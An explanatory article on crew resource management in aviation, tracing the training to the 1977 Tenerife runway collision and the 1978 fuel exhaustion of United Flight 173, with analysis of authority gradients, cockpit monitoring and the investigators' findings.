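# Crew resource management: its origins in airline accidents, its evidence, and its use in medicine and in teams with AI

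## What is crew resource management, and how is work divided in an airline cockpit?

Crew resource management (CRM) is training and practice in using all the people, information and equipment available to a crew to fly safely. Airlines adopted it after a run of accidents in the 1970s, including the collision of two Boeing 747s on the runway at Tenerife in 1977 and the crash of United Airlines Flight 173, which ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, in 1978. In both accidents, a junior member of the crew had information that could have saved the aircraft, but the captain did not act on it.

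Crew resource management was at first called "cockpit resource management". Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, trace the name to a workshop that NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, held for the industry in 1979. "Cockpit" became "crew" in the mid-1980s. They connect the change with a new interest in how the crew works as a group. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says in its guidance to airlines, *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), that the name changed because the courses had spread to flight attendants, maintenance staff and others who work outside the cockpit. The law now requires the training for both pilots and cabin crew, according to *Whither CRM?* by Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026).

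Much of CRM's content is older than its name. The Royal Aeronautical Society, in *Crew Resource Management*, notes that pilots had always spoken of "airmanship" and "captaincy", but that nobody had formally defined either. CRM breaks them down into non-technical skills: communication, leadership, teamwork, decision making, workload management and situation awareness, which means knowing what the aircraft is doing and what it is about to do. When a warning light comes on during an approach, a captain uses a non-technical skill by handing the flying to the first officer before opening the manual. Holding the aircraft on its approach path is a technical skill.

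The captain stays in command, and the crew does not vote on decisions. NASA's summary of the training calls for captains to show "firm leadership that nonetheless encourages participation and critique by subordinates". In *Today's Professional Airline Pilot* (1990), Harry Orlady, a retired United Airlines captain, responded to the worry that teamwork would weaken command by arguing that the crew concept reinforces the chain of command. The regulator evidently sees no conflict either, since FAA (2022) guidance allows airlines to teach leadership and command in their CRM courses. CRM changes the information that reaches the captain before the captain decides. According to the FAA's *Transport Airplane* accident library, the captain's decisions in the early years of the airlines were always the "right" ones, with little or no input from anyone else. Under the 2004 guidance, airlines should state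 in their manuals that one pilot may question another's decision and will not be penalized for an appropriate question.

The FAA also holds that CRM cannot make up for a lack of flying proficiency, and that proficient pilots can still crash if they fail to coordinate. It does not expect anyone to think back to the course in an emergency, and calls doing so "probably undesirable". Crews have to build the habits on ordinary flights, when there is time to practise them.

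### Who does what in the cockpit

A large jet of the 1970s usually had a cockpit crew of three. The captain commanded the flight and was responsible for it. The first officer, or copilot, was a qualified pilot who shared the flying. The flight engineer, or second officer, sat behind them at a separate panel and managed the engines, the fuel and the electrical and hydraulic systems. Sams, in *Foundations of Cockpit Resource Management (CRM) Training*, recalls earlier crews of up to five, which included people for navigation and radio work until better electronics and automation reduced the number. Most airliners now fly with two pilots, and automatic systems do most of what the flight engineer did.

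On any flight, one pilot is the pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path by hand or through the autopilot. The other is the pilot monitoring, who typically works the radio, reads the checklists, watches the instruments and challenges anything that looks wrong. These roles don't depend on rank. The captain and first officer commonly take turns, so the captain is often the pilot monitoring.

The monitoring pilot was called the "pilot not flying" until the early 2000s, when the industry and the FAA changed the name to stress that monitoring is a job in itself. Orlady had stressed this more than a decade earlier, arguing that in virtually every serious case a lapse by the monitoring pilot comes first, and that this lapse is as critical as the flying pilot's mistake. He also thought that captains were weak at monitoring, and cited the number of accidents that happened while the copilot was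 flying, though he gave no count.

Monitoring depends on both pilots knowing what should happen next. They know this from standard operating procedures, which set out who does what, in what order and in what words, for each phase of flight. These procedures include checklists, which the crew reads through, usually aloud, to confirm that nothing vital is missing, and callouts, which are fixed phrases that one pilot speaks at set moments, such as on passing a certain height. When the procedure sets a speed for a certain point, the monitoring pilot can see at once that the aircraft is too fast. The same speed would be harder to judge if every captain had a private method, because it might be a mistake or might be the plan. The FAA therefore describes standard procedures as the crew's shared mental model.

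In August 1987, missing one item led to a fatal accident at Detroit. The crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 took off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed. The system that should have warned them had no electrical power, and they had talked about things unrelated to the flight while taxiing to the runway. Everyone aboard died except one small child.

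Crews also work within limits that other people set. An air traffic controller gives a crew a clearance, which is permission to do one specified thing, such as follow a route, climb to an altitude, take off or land. A crew with a clearance for its route still needs another to take off. A crew must also keep to its assigned altitude, because the controller may have put another aircraft on the level just above.

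*Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet*, a 1984 paper by the NASA psychologist Foushee, describes a case from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential database of pilots' and controllers' reports of their own near misses. A controller had told a crew to level off at 21,000 feet. The copilot saw the captain climbing through that height and mentioned it, but too quietly for the captain to hear. The copilot then repeated it and pointed at the altimeter. The captain, who had misread the instrument by 1,000 feet, took the aircraft back down.

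The copilot's hesitation is an example of the authority gradient, the difference in perceived authority between a leader and a subordinate. When the gradient is steep, the subordinate hesitates to challenge the leader. Some captains steepen it by their own behaviour. In another report to the same database, a copilot kept repeating a controller's speed restriction, and the captain told the copilot to "just look out the damn window".

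The copilot at 21,000 feet, by contrast, called the captain approachable, saw no real reason to have held back, and blamed a habit common among copilots of "double-checking everything before we say anything to the captain". Foushee's explanation is that copilots learn to stay silent with harsh captains and then do the same with the others. Two reports cannot establish that explanation, but they do show that a pleasant captain is not enough to flatten the gradient.

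Evidence of this kind was hard to get before the cockpit voice recorder and the full-flight simulator. The recorder keeps the crew's speech and other cockpit sounds on a protected recording, so investigators can learn after a crash whether anyone gave a warning, in what words, and what the captain answered. SKYbrary's *Crew Resource Management (CRM)*, an article in an online aviation safety reference, presents the training as a response to what these recorders and flight data recorders revealed about the causes of accidents. The simulator is a working copy of a cockpit on a moving platform, with a view through the windows. A crew can fly a whole trip in it and make a mistake that would be fatal in flight without being hurt, and a researcher can give the same problem to one crew after another.

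### The second pilot as a safety device

According to Helmreich and Foushee in *Why CRM?*, airlines added a second pilot as aircraft grew more complex, to share the work and make errors less likely to go uncaught. They write that airlines at first saw the copilot more as a backup than as a member of a team. An airliner's extra hydraulic systems serve a similar purpose, since they keep a single failure from bringing the aircraft down.

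A backup pilot differs from a backup pump in one respect. The pump does its work whatever the state of the main one, while a first officer has to notice the captain's error, say so, and be believed, or else take the controls. The chance that the crew corrects an error is therefore a product:

P(corrected) = P(first officer notices) × P(speaks up, having noticed) × P(captain acts, having heard)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a first officer notices 90 per cent of the captain's errors and mentions half of those, and that the captain acts on 90 per cent of the warnings. The crew then corrects 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 41 per cent, of the captain's errors. If the first officer noticed every error, that would rise only to 45 per cent. If the first officer still noticed 90 per cent but mentioned 90 per cent of those, it would rise to 73 per cent. The share corrected cannot exceed the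 lowest of the three rates, and if any rate is zero, having a second pilot gives no protection against the captain's errors.

Foushee found that accidents had happened because crew members did not pass on information they had, or because they passed it on and the captain took no notice. He also cites a 1971 report by Harper, Kidera and Cullen on simulator trials at a major airline. In these trials, the captain pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point on the final approach, in bad weather and poor visibility. In about a quarter of the flights, the aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over.

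That figure needs careful interpretation, because the trials tested whether first officers would take control, which is more demanding than giving a spoken warning, and because a subtle incapacity is by design hard to spot. Some of the first officers may have seen the danger and deferred, while others may not have seen it in time. Foushee says only that they failed to act "for some reason". The result still shows poor redundancy in the crew, since a fit and qualified second pilot was present on every one of those flights.

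Training had done little to prepare first officers for this role. A pilot's career begins with a solo flight, and for decades airlines continued to examine pilots individually. Helmreich and Foushee cite one major airline's 1952 guidelines, under which the first officer was not to correct the captain's errors during the captain's proficiency check. Foushee doubted the assumption behind this approach, that able individuals make an able crew, and compared crews with sports teams. A 1974 study by Jones had found that individual players' skills predicted 90 per cent of a baseball team's effectiveness but only 35 per cent of a basketball team's, because basketball depends much more on players working together. Likening a cockpit crew to a basketball team is an argument by analogy, but the simulator trials suggest that the likeness holds.

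### Why attention turned to crews in the 1970s

The jets that entered airline service in the 1950s were far more reliable than the piston aircraft before them, and accidents fell steeply. Much of the fall came from fewer engine and airframe failures, so people caused a larger share of the accidents that remained (Flight Safety Foundation, 1991), which can happen even if pilots get no worse.

The share of accidents attributed to pilots depends on which accidents and causes are counted. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents, named a pilot factor among the causes of 58 per cent of fatal accidents to US air carriers from 1964 to 1969. *An Analysis of Pilot Error-Related Aircraft Accidents* (Kowalsky, Masters and colleagues, 1974), a study for NASA, reports this figure, which covers all kinds of operation and includes accidents in which the pilot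 was one cause among several. It also reports that pilots or other personnel were a cause or factor in 55 per cent of all air carrier accidents, fatal or not.

Boeing instead counted jets worldwide that were damaged beyond economical repair, and listed a single primary cause for each. In its figures, which Orlady reprints, the flight crew was the primary cause of 240 of the 328 losses with a known cause between 1959 and 1987, or 73 per cent. Subtracting the last ten years leaves 158 of 211 for the period up to 1977, or 75 per cent. The crew's share was already high early in the jet age and changed little afterwards. Any rise must have come with the change from piston aircraft to jets, which the table cannot show because it begins in 1959.

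A third count produced a very different result. Staff of the US Aviation Safety Commission sorted 593 accidents from 1970 to 1985 by primary cause. In the table printed in Flight Safety Foundation (1988), pilots account for only 13 per cent of the accidents to scheduled domestic airlines, equipment for 25 per cent and seat belts for 26 per cent. The large share for seat belts suggests that in many of these accidents somebody was hurt in the cabin and the aircraft kept flying. Crews matter most in the accidents that destroy aircraft, which were the ones investigators in the 1970s wanted to explain.

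The label "pilot error" did not explain these accidents. Kowalsky and colleagues complained that it hid the many circumstances that had led to a pilot's mistake, and that blaming the pilot would not stop the next one from repeating it unless somebody changed the design, procedures or training. With that in mind, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center interviewed airline pilots, searched the confidential reports, and reviewed jet transport accidents around the world from 1968 to 1976. According to Sams, the review found 62 accidents that involved poor management of the people and information in the cockpit.

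The count of 62 doesn't show how common the problem was, because there is no total to compare it with. The review was more useful for showing what the accidents had in common. Crews had become absorbed in minor mechanical problems. Captains had not delegated tasks or set priorities, nobody had monitored the flight properly, and crews had not used data that was available to them.

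## What went wrong in the KLM cockpit at Tenerife in 1977?

On 27 March 1977, a bomb exploded in the passenger terminal at Las Palmas, on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria. Fearing a second bomb, the authorities closed the airport and sent much of its arriving traffic to Los Rodeos, a smaller airport on the neighbouring island of Tenerife. Two Boeing 747s on charter flights landed there, one from the Dutch airline KLM and one from Pan American (Pan Am). That afternoon the KLM aircraft began its takeoff while the Pan Am aircraft was still taxiing towards it on the same runway. The collision killed all 248 people on the KLM aircraft and 335 of the 396 on the Pan Am aircraft. According to the FAA's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, the 583 deaths remain the most in any aviation accident.

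The diverted jets had filled the parking area and blocked the taxiway beside the runway, so departing crews had to taxi along the runway and turn round at the far end to take off. The tower had no ground radar, and drifting cloud hid both aircraft from the controllers and from each other. Seventeen minutes before the accident, visibility was 2 to 3 kilometres. Twelve minutes later, it was 300 metres.

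### Why the captain was in a hurry

The KLM captain, Jacob Veldhuyzen van Zanten, was the airline's chief flying instructor. He still had to take his passengers to Las Palmas and then fly back to Amsterdam within a legal limit on his crew's working hours. Dutch captains had once been allowed to extend that limit to finish a service. New rules ended this, and a captain who exceeded the limit could face prosecution.

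The limit had also become hard to work out. Until December 1976 a captain could calculate it from a few factors, but the new method was too complicated to use in the cockpit, so KLM urged its crews to ask the company. According to the Spanish investigators' report, which appears in translation in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety, Tragedy at Teneriffe*, the captain radioed Amsterdam from Tenerife. The operations office told him there should be no problem if he took off before a certain time. If he risked exceeding the limit, the office would send a telex to Las Palmas. The investigators thought this uncertainty weighed on the crew.

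The captain took on 55,500 litres of fuel while he waited, although the flight to Las Palmas lasts only about 25 minutes. The investigators supposed that he wanted to avoid queuing for fuel there. Refuelling took about half an hour and delayed the Pan Am aircraft parked behind, whose crew had measured the gap and found it too narrow to pass.

The weather added to the pressure of the time limit. If visibility fell below the minimum for takeoff, the captain would have to wait, and his crew could exceed its legal hours. SmartCockpit's *Hurry Up Syndrom*, an article on time pressure in flying, quotes him urging haste before the weather could "close again completely".

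### The last two minutes

The KLM aircraft taxied to the end of the runway and turned round. The Pan Am aircraft followed it down the runway, with instructions to leave by the third exit on the left. The Pan Am captain thought he had heard "first", so his first officer asked again, and the controller counted "one, two, three". The exits had no signs, and the crew identified the first two through the cloud but went past the third.

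The KLM pilots were busy with a checklist while taxiing and put off receiving their route clearance, so they reached the takeoff position without a route clearance or a takeoff clearance. NOVA's annotated transcript, *The Final Eight Minutes*, gives the times of the events that followed.

At 17:05:41 the first officer, Klaas Meurs, apparently reacting to the captain's hand on the throttles, said, "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC [air traffic control] clearance." The captain said he knew and told Meurs to ask for it. Meurs then combined two separate matters in one call to the tower, saying that the aircraft was ready for takeoff and that it was waiting for its ATC clearance.

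The controller answered only one of the crew's requests. He gave them a route: the beacon to fly to, the altitude to climb to, and a right turn "after takeoff". The message contained the word "takeoff" but no permission to take off. The captain said "Yes" as the message ended.

Meurs began to read the route back, as crews must. Less than two seconds into his reply, the captain released the brakes, and about a second later he said "Let's go". Meurs, still transmitting, ended with words that most transcribers have heard as "we are now at takeoff", though he may have said "taking off". The controller thought he meant that the aircraft was in position and waiting. That was a natural interpretation, because when the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first played the tower tape together, hardly anyone realised that the aircraft was already moving.

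The controller answered "OK", and after a pause of a second or two added "Stand by for takeoff, I will call you." The Pan Am pilots, alarmed by what they had heard, called at the same moment to say that they were still taxiing down the runway. Because the two transmissions were on the same frequency, they interfered with each other and produced a squeal in the KLM cockpit. According to the times in the Spanish report, the squeal began just over a second after the controller started to speak and lasted a little under three seconds, so the "OK" came through clearly but the squeal covered the instruction to wait and Pan Am's warning.

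The next radio exchange came through without interference. The controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when the runway was clear, and they said they would. The KLM aircraft had by then been rolling for about 20 seconds. Its flight engineer, Willem Schreuder, asked in Dutch, "Is he not clear, then?" The captain did not catch the question. Schreuder asked again, this time naming the Pan American, and the captain answered with an emphatic "Oh, yes". Neither Schreuder nor Meurs objected further. The captain saw the other 747 too late to stop and pulled the nose up early. The KLM aircraft was airborne when its main landing gear hit the Pan Am fuselage, about 13 seconds after his answer to Schreuder.

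Schreuder's question probably came early enough for the crew to stop before the collision. The KLM aircraft was moving at roughly 140 knots (260 km/h) when it collided, about 38 seconds after it started from standstill. If it accelerated evenly, it was doing about 90 knots when the captain answered and was some 800 metres from the point of collision. If the crew took three seconds to react, they could have stopped within that distance by braking only slightly harder than the aircraft had accelerated. This rough estimate ignores the state of the runway surface. But Meurs did not call out V1, the speed beyond which a crew can no longer count on stopping on the runway, until eight seconds after the captain's answer.

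### How Spain, the Netherlands and the pilots' union explained it

The Spanish Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) names the captain's conduct as the fundamental cause, under four heads:

1. He took off without clearance.
2. He did not obey the tower's instruction to stand by for takeoff.
3. He did not abandon the takeoff when the Pan Am crew reported that they were still on the runway.
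4. He told the flight engineer emphatically that the Pan Am aircraft had left the runway.

The first and fourth are certain from the transcript. The second and third depend on what the captain could hear. The Spanish investigators accepted that the squeal had made the messages less clear, but concluded that they were still intelligible. If the messages were in fact unintelligible, he cannot have disobeyed the instruction to stand by, and his only evidence that the runway was occupied was the later exchange that prompted Schreuder's question.

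The investigators then asked how such an experienced pilot could make such a basic error. They pointed to the growing tension over duty time and weather, the sudden changes in visibility, and the overlapping transmissions. They also listed inadequate language on the radio, Pan Am's missed exit, and the congestion that had put two aircraft on one runway. They thought the bomb and the refuelling contributed only indirectly.

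They also suggest that the captain's work as an instructor may have shaped his habits. He had trained pilots for more than ten years and flown few ordinary routes during that time. In a simulator, the instructor usually plays the controller and issues the takeoff clearance himself, and many sessions have no radio calls. He had therefore spent years in a setting where he did not have to wait for a tower's clearance before takeoff. Nobody can show that this affected him at Tenerife, but it would help explain why he treated a route clearance as permission to take off.

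The Dutch civil aviation authorities agreed that the KLM captain had taken off "prematurely" but objected to blaming him alone. They said the crew and the tower had misunderstood each other, and argued that the route clearance was ambiguous enough to pass for a takeoff clearance. As evidence, they cited the Pan Am pilots, who had broken in on the radio because they also saw that the KLM crew might take it that way. The Dutch also noted that the collision would not have happened if Pan Am had turned off at the third exit. Sounds on the recording suggested to them that the controllers had a football match on the radio and may have been distracted.

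The US Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, studied the human factors in its own *Aircraft Accident Report*, which examined the exit that Pan Am had missed. To use that exit, a 747 would have had to make two turns of 148 degrees, the second onto the taxiway, and ALPA called the second turn "a practical impossibility". The fourth exit needed only two turns of 35 degrees.

ALPA also suggested why only the flight engineer, Schreuder, reacted to the last radio exchange. The controller had been calling the Pan Am aircraft "Clipper 1736" but now called it "Papa Alpha 1736", so the KLM pilots may not have realised which aircraft the message concerned. Both pilots were also busy with the takeoff in worsening visibility, while Schreuder had finished his checks and had attention to spare.

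All three bodies had a stake in the findings. Spain ran the tower, the Netherlands had written the duty-time rules and was home to the airline, and ALPA represents pilots. They disagreed mostly about how much each cause should count, since nobody disputed that the KLM aircraft had no takeoff clearance. KLM eventually accepted responsibility and compensated the victims' families.

### Was it an accident of hierarchy?

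The Spanish investigators were more cautious than later accounts, which often say that nobody dared to contradict the captain. They wrote that Meurs and Schreuder made no further objections "perhaps" because the captain's great prestige made so large an error hard to imagine. They found nothing abnormal about authority in the cockpit in the voice recording, and said only that the circumstances "could have" led Meurs to assume that his captain was right.

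The authority gradient in the KLM cockpit came more from position and reputation than from flying time. The captain appeared in KLM's advertisements, and about two months before the accident he had certified Meurs to fly the 747. Meurs had 95 hours on the type, compared with the captain's 1,545. Schreuder, however, had more than 17,000 total flying hours, compared with the captain's 11,700.

Both subordinates spoke up. Half a minute before the takeoff began, Meurs, the first officer, stopped the captain in plain words, and the captain did as he suggested. This is hard to reconcile with a first officer too intimidated to correct his captain, or with a captain who would not take correction. When the aircraft began to move a second time, Meurs said nothing to the captain. He may have deferred to him, or he may have believed, as the captain did, that they now had clearance. His radio call, "we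 are now at takeoff," fits either explanation, and it could also have been an attempt to alert the tower without confronting the captain. Investigators could not question the crew because all three men died.

Schreuder's case better supports the hierarchy explanation. He noticed what the pilots had missed and raised it twice, but the crew did not act on it. He phrased his doubt as a question, which the captain could dismiss by answering. A call to stop would have been harder to dismiss, and airlines later taught crews how to move from asking questions to making such calls. But rank may not explain why Schreuder then fell silent. He may simply have believed the captain, who answered confidently and was looking down the runway.

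The captain's juniors were therefore not frightened into silence. But the transcript shows that he settled a safety question by assertion and that nobody checked his answer by radio. Rank probably made that easier. This unchecked assertion was one of several causes. The two aircraft would not have collided if the cloud had come later, if Pan Am had taken the third exit, or if the two radio calls had come a few seconds apart and the captain had heeded them.

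### What changed on the radio

After the accident, aviation authorities around the world tightened the standard phrases that pilots and controllers use. Pilots and controllers now say "takeoff" only when a takeoff clearance is given or cancelled, and "departure" at all other times. A pilot must repeat the key parts of an instruction and may not acknowledge it with "OK" or "Roger" alone. A controller who gives a route clearance to an aircraft already lined up on the runway must begin with "hold position".

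Under these rules Meurs would have reported that he was ready for departure. The controller's reply would have opened with an order to stay put and would not have mentioned takeoff, so the captain would have been much less likely to mistake it for permission to go. Spain also installed ground radar at the airport so controllers could follow aircraft they could not see.

The new phrases apply to radio calls between an aircraft and the ground. Schreuder asked his captain the question inside the cockpit, so no rule about radio language would have changed the answer.

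## Why did United Airlines Flight 173 run out of fuel in 1978?

On the evening of 28 December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 flying from New York to Portland, Oregon, via Denver ran out of fuel and crashed in a Portland suburb. Ten of the 189 people aboard died, and 23 were seriously injured. The plane had reached Portland on time, in good weather and with the planned amount of fuel. It then circled for about an hour while the crew dealt with a fault in the landing gear.

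The NTSB's *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon, December 28, 1978* (1979) lists the crew's experience. Captain Malburn McBroom, aged 52, had 27,638 flying hours. First Officer Beebe had 5,209 and had become a DC-8 first officer only in June 1978. Flight Engineer Forrest Mendenhall had 3,895 hours in that job.

### An hour over Portland

Beebe was flying the approach. At about 8,000 feet he asked for the landing gear, and the captain lowered it. The crew felt a heavy thump, and the aircraft swung to the right. A green light showed that the nose gear was down, but the lights for the main gear did not come on.

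Corrosion had weakened the joint between a rod and the piston that controlled the right main gear. The joint pulled apart, the gear fell freely, and the fall disabled the switch that worked the cockpit light. The gear was down and locked, but the crew could not be sure.

At 17:12 the crew told the controller about the problem and began to circle at 5,000 feet. Mendenhall checked the mechanical indicators on top of the wings, which showed the main gear down and locked. United's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence. Nearly half an hour after reporting the fault, the captain called the airline's maintenance staff in San Francisco, who confirmed that the crew had done everything possible. The Board concluded that Flight 173 could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the malfunction.

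The captain wanted the cabin crew to prepare the passengers before the emergency landing. He told San Francisco that he had about 7,000 lb of fuel and would hold for another 15 or 20 minutes. He agreed to an estimated landing time of 18:05, but added, "I'm not gonna hurry the girls." The manual required him to tell the senior flight attendant how long she had, but he set no limit.

According to the Board's account, reprinted in AVweb's *Close-Up*, Beebe asked Mendenhall at 17:46:52 how much fuel they had, and Mendenhall said 5,000 lb. Two minutes later Beebe asked the captain, who gave the same figure. The fuel pump warning lights then began to blink, as they do when about 5,000 lb remains.

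At 17:50 the captain asked Mendenhall to work out the landing weight, allowing for "another fifteen minutes" in the air. "Fifteen minutes?" said Beebe. The captain told Mendenhall to assume 3,000 or 4,000 lb of fuel. "Not enough," Mendenhall answered. "Fifteen minutes is gonna – really run us low on fuel here." He then gave the captain a landing weight based on 3,000 lb of fuel. A minute later the captain had him tell United's Portland office that they would land with about 4,000 lb.

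Beebe asked about fuel again at 17:56:53, and Mendenhall said 4,000 lb. The captain then sent Mendenhall, who managed the fuel system, to check on the cabin. While he was away, for about four minutes, the two pilots discussed the evacuation and the brakes. At 18:01 the controller gave them a turn away from the airport, and Beebe accepted it.

Mendenhall came back and said at 18:02:22, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." The airport was then about five nautical miles (9 km) away. The captain said "Okay" and explained which fuel pumps to switch off if the gear collapsed on landing. When the controller asked how much fuel they had, the captain said "about four thousand, well, make it three thousand". The crew spent the next few minutes testing the gear warning horn and discussing whether the brakes would work normally.

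At about 18:06:40, with the cabin ready, the captain said that they would land in about five minutes. They were 17 nautical miles from the airport. Almost at the same moment, Beebe said that an engine was failing. The captain asked "Why?" twice, and Beebe answered, "Fuel." The captain then requested clearance for an approach for the first time since the gear had dropped.

Beebe called for the aircraft to be put "on the ground" at 18:08:45. At 18:10, with the total fuel gauge reading 1,000 lb, the captain had Mendenhall reset a circuit breaker to see whether the gear lights would come on. By 18:14 the remaining engines were failing and Beebe had sent a mayday call. The DC-8 crashed among trees and houses about six nautical miles from the airport. It had no usable fuel left, and no fire broke out. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and Mendenhall died.

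### Turning pounds into minutes

With its gear down and its flaps partly extended, the DC-8 burned about 13,209 lb of fuel an hour, or 220 lb a minute. It began the hold with 13,334 lb:

13,334 lb ÷ 220 lb per minute ≈ 61 minutes

When the hold began just after 17:12, the plane had enough fuel to last until about 18:13. At 18:13:38, the captain said of the engines, "They're all going."

The crew could have made the same calculation from any of their later readings. The table compares the amounts they mentioned with the estimates in the FAA's *Reported Fuel Time Line* (2022). The last two columns come from dividing the crew's figure by 220 lb a minute.

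| Time | Who mentioned it | Crew's figure (lb) | FAA estimate (lb) | Minutes left | Tanks empty |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 17:40:47 | Captain, to maintenance | 7,000 | 7,073 | 32 | 18:13 |
| 17:48:54 | Captain, to first officer | 5,000 | 5,287 | 23 | 18:12 |
| 17:56:53 | Flight engineer, to first officer | 4,000 | 3,531 | 18 | 18:15 |
| 18:02:22 | Flight engineer, to cockpit | 3,000 | 2,325 | 14 | 18:16 |

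The fuel readings were rough, partly because the total fuel gauge moved in steps of 1,000 lb, but they all indicated that the fuel would run out between 18:12 and 18:16.

The plan to land at 18:05 with 4,000 lb of fuel was impossible. The aircraft had 5,000 lb at 17:49 and would burn about 3,500 lb in the 16 minutes before landing. That would leave about 1,500 lb, enough for another seven minutes. To land with 4,000 lb, it would have had to burn fuel at less than a third of its actual rate. Mendenhall's estimate of 3,000 lb after another 15 minutes was also too high, because about 1,700 lb would have remained.

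The crew may have misjudged how long they could hold because the gear and flaps were down. United's planning figures allowed 7,800 lb for 45 minutes of holding at 5,000 feet with both retracted, or about 173 lb a minute. At that rate, the initial fuel would have lasted 77 minutes, but only about 2,200 lb would have remained at 18:05, so the lower rate cannot explain the captain's figure of 4,000 lb.

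The Board did not think faulty or confusing gauges explained the loss of fuel, although the introduction to a reprint of its findings in Australian Aviation's *Air Safety* (1980) blames "crucial misreadings" of them. United had fitted new gauges to this aircraft in May, and the crew had to multiply the reading for a single tank by 100 and the reading for total fuel by 1,000. But the amounts the crew mentioned during the hold were close to the true ones, and the Board found signs of confusion over the multipliers only after the first engine had begun to fail. The Board also considered whether the captain had burned off fuel on purpose to reduce the risk of fire. It found no evidence of this and thought he would have told his crew if he had.

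According to the Board, the accident became inevitable at about the time the aircraft turned away from the airport. The Board may have placed that point slightly too early. By the FAA's estimate, the crew still had between ten and eleven minutes of fuel at 18:02:22, when the airport was five nautical miles away. They might have reached it if they had turned towards it immediately. Four minutes later, they had flown another 12 nautical miles from the airport and had about six minutes of fuel.

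### Why nobody gave a time

The Board found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to monitor the fuel properly and to respond to the low fuel level and his crew's remarks about it. He was preoccupied with the landing gear and with preparing for an emergency landing. The Board also found that the other two flight crew members contributed to the accident because they either did not fully understand how critical the fuel level was or did not manage to convey their concern.

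Those alternatives imply different remedies, because training people to speak up helps only if they have noticed the danger. Mendenhall may not have fully noticed it. As the engines failed he said, "Five thousand in there...but we lost it," and later that the fuel "sure went to hell all of a sudden". Beebe seems to have been more worried. He asked about fuel three times, questioned the extra 15 minutes, and knew at once why the engine was failing. But he did not object to the turn away from the airport.

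Later summaries are more certain than this evidence allows, and they disagree about who did not speak up enough. A passage that AVweb prints with the Board's report says the first officer knew the fuel was low but did not say so convincingly. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-8-61* instead says the second officer, Mendenhall, did not express enough concern.

The captain had heard how much fuel was left, and had read out one of the amounts himself. But the Board found that, until it was too late to recover, nobody mentioned how long the fuel would last. Mendenhall came closest when he warned about running "low", but a captain could take that to mean a thin reserve on landing. A specific time, such as "We'll be out of fuel at quarter past six", would have been much harder to misunderstand.

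The Board thought that a captain's stature and management style "may exert subtle pressure" on a crew to agree, and that a first officer who seems to accept a bad decision can reinforce it. These were general observations, and the Board did not describe McBroom as a bully. He answered Beebe's questions about fuel and did not rebuke Mendenhall for saying "Not enough". The FAA suggests that McBroom's much greater experience may have made the others rely on him more and question him openly less. This is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the recording.

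United's manual already told crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately, so that he "is aware of and understands the particular situation". By that standard, a crew member who read out a fuel figure also had to make sure that the captain understood what it meant.

The Board also found that apparently nobody was specifically assigned to watch the fuel while the crew worked on the gear. The flight engineer's normal duties included monitoring range and fuel flow, but the captain gave him other tasks and then sent him out of the cockpit. The Board said a crew in this position should set a deadline for starting the approach and keep track of time and distance from the runway. A deadline would have helped even if Beebe and Mendenhall had been too deferential to argue, because they could have simply reminded the captain of the time.

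### The "recurring problem"

The Board called the Portland accident an example of "a recurring problem", in which cockpit management and teamwork break down while a crew deals with a malfunction in flight. It named no earlier accidents in that passage, but two from 1972 are comparable.

The closer match is Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 that crashed in the Florida Everglades on 29 December 1972. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Lockheed L-1011-385-1 TriStar 1 N310EA, Friday 29 December 1972* lists 101 deaths among the 176 people aboard. The crew had broken off their approach to Miami because of a suspected nose-gear fault and climbed to 2,000 feet. According to the NTSB's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida, December 29, 1972*, all three crew members and a fourth person in the cockpit became engrossed in the fault. Somebody accidentally disconnected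 the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend. The FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* reports that the investigators blamed an improper division of duties as well as a failure to monitor the flight path. As at Portland, a landing-gear fault drew the crew's attention away from a greater danger. But the United crew discussed their fuel repeatedly, whereas assertiveness would not have saved Flight 401 because nobody aboard noticed the descent in time to warn the others.

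On 18 June 1972, a British European Airways Trident with no initial malfunction stalled soon after takeoff and crashed near Staines, west of London, killing all 118 people aboard. The AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry* (1973) found that Captain Key, aged 51, had flown too slowly during the climb. Someone retracted the droops, the movable front edges of the wings that helped the aircraft fly at low speed, at 162 knots, although the minimum speed for doing so was 225 knots. A safety device pushed the nose down three times, and then a member of the crew switched it off. An autopsy showed a recent tear in the lining of one of the captain's coronary arteries, and the inquiry believed that pain had impaired his reasoning. Two junior pilots, aged 22 and 24, should have caught the low speed. The younger, Second Officer Keighley, had watched the captain lose his temper with a colleague before the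 flight, and the inquiry thought him unlikely to question a captain readily. As at Portland, subordinates failed to correct a captain's error, but at Staines they had well under a minute to do it, and their captain was ill. The Trident had no cockpit voice recorder, so nobody knows whether either of them gave a warning.

The Staines inquiry also cited simulator trials, published in 1971, that closely resemble those of Harper and colleagues. A quarter of the first 18 flights crashed. Crews on another 18 flights first had a short briefing on subtle incapacity and on what to do if the flying pilot did not respond to a large deviation, and none of these flights crashed. The numbers are small, and the second group knew what to look for. Still, the trials suggest that some copilots failed to take over because nobody had prepared them to, which training could change.

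### What the Board recommended

Three of the recommendations in the Board's Portland report concerned the fuel gauges. In the fourth, A-79-47, the Board asked the FAA to have its inspectors urge airlines to teach their crews "flightdeck resource management". The Board wanted captains to learn the value of involving their crews in decisions, and the rest of the cockpit crew to learn assertiveness. In its analysis, the Board said that assertiveness training should be standard for cabin crew too.

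The recommendation asked inspectors only to "urge" the airlines, which left the decision to them. United introduced its own course in 1981.

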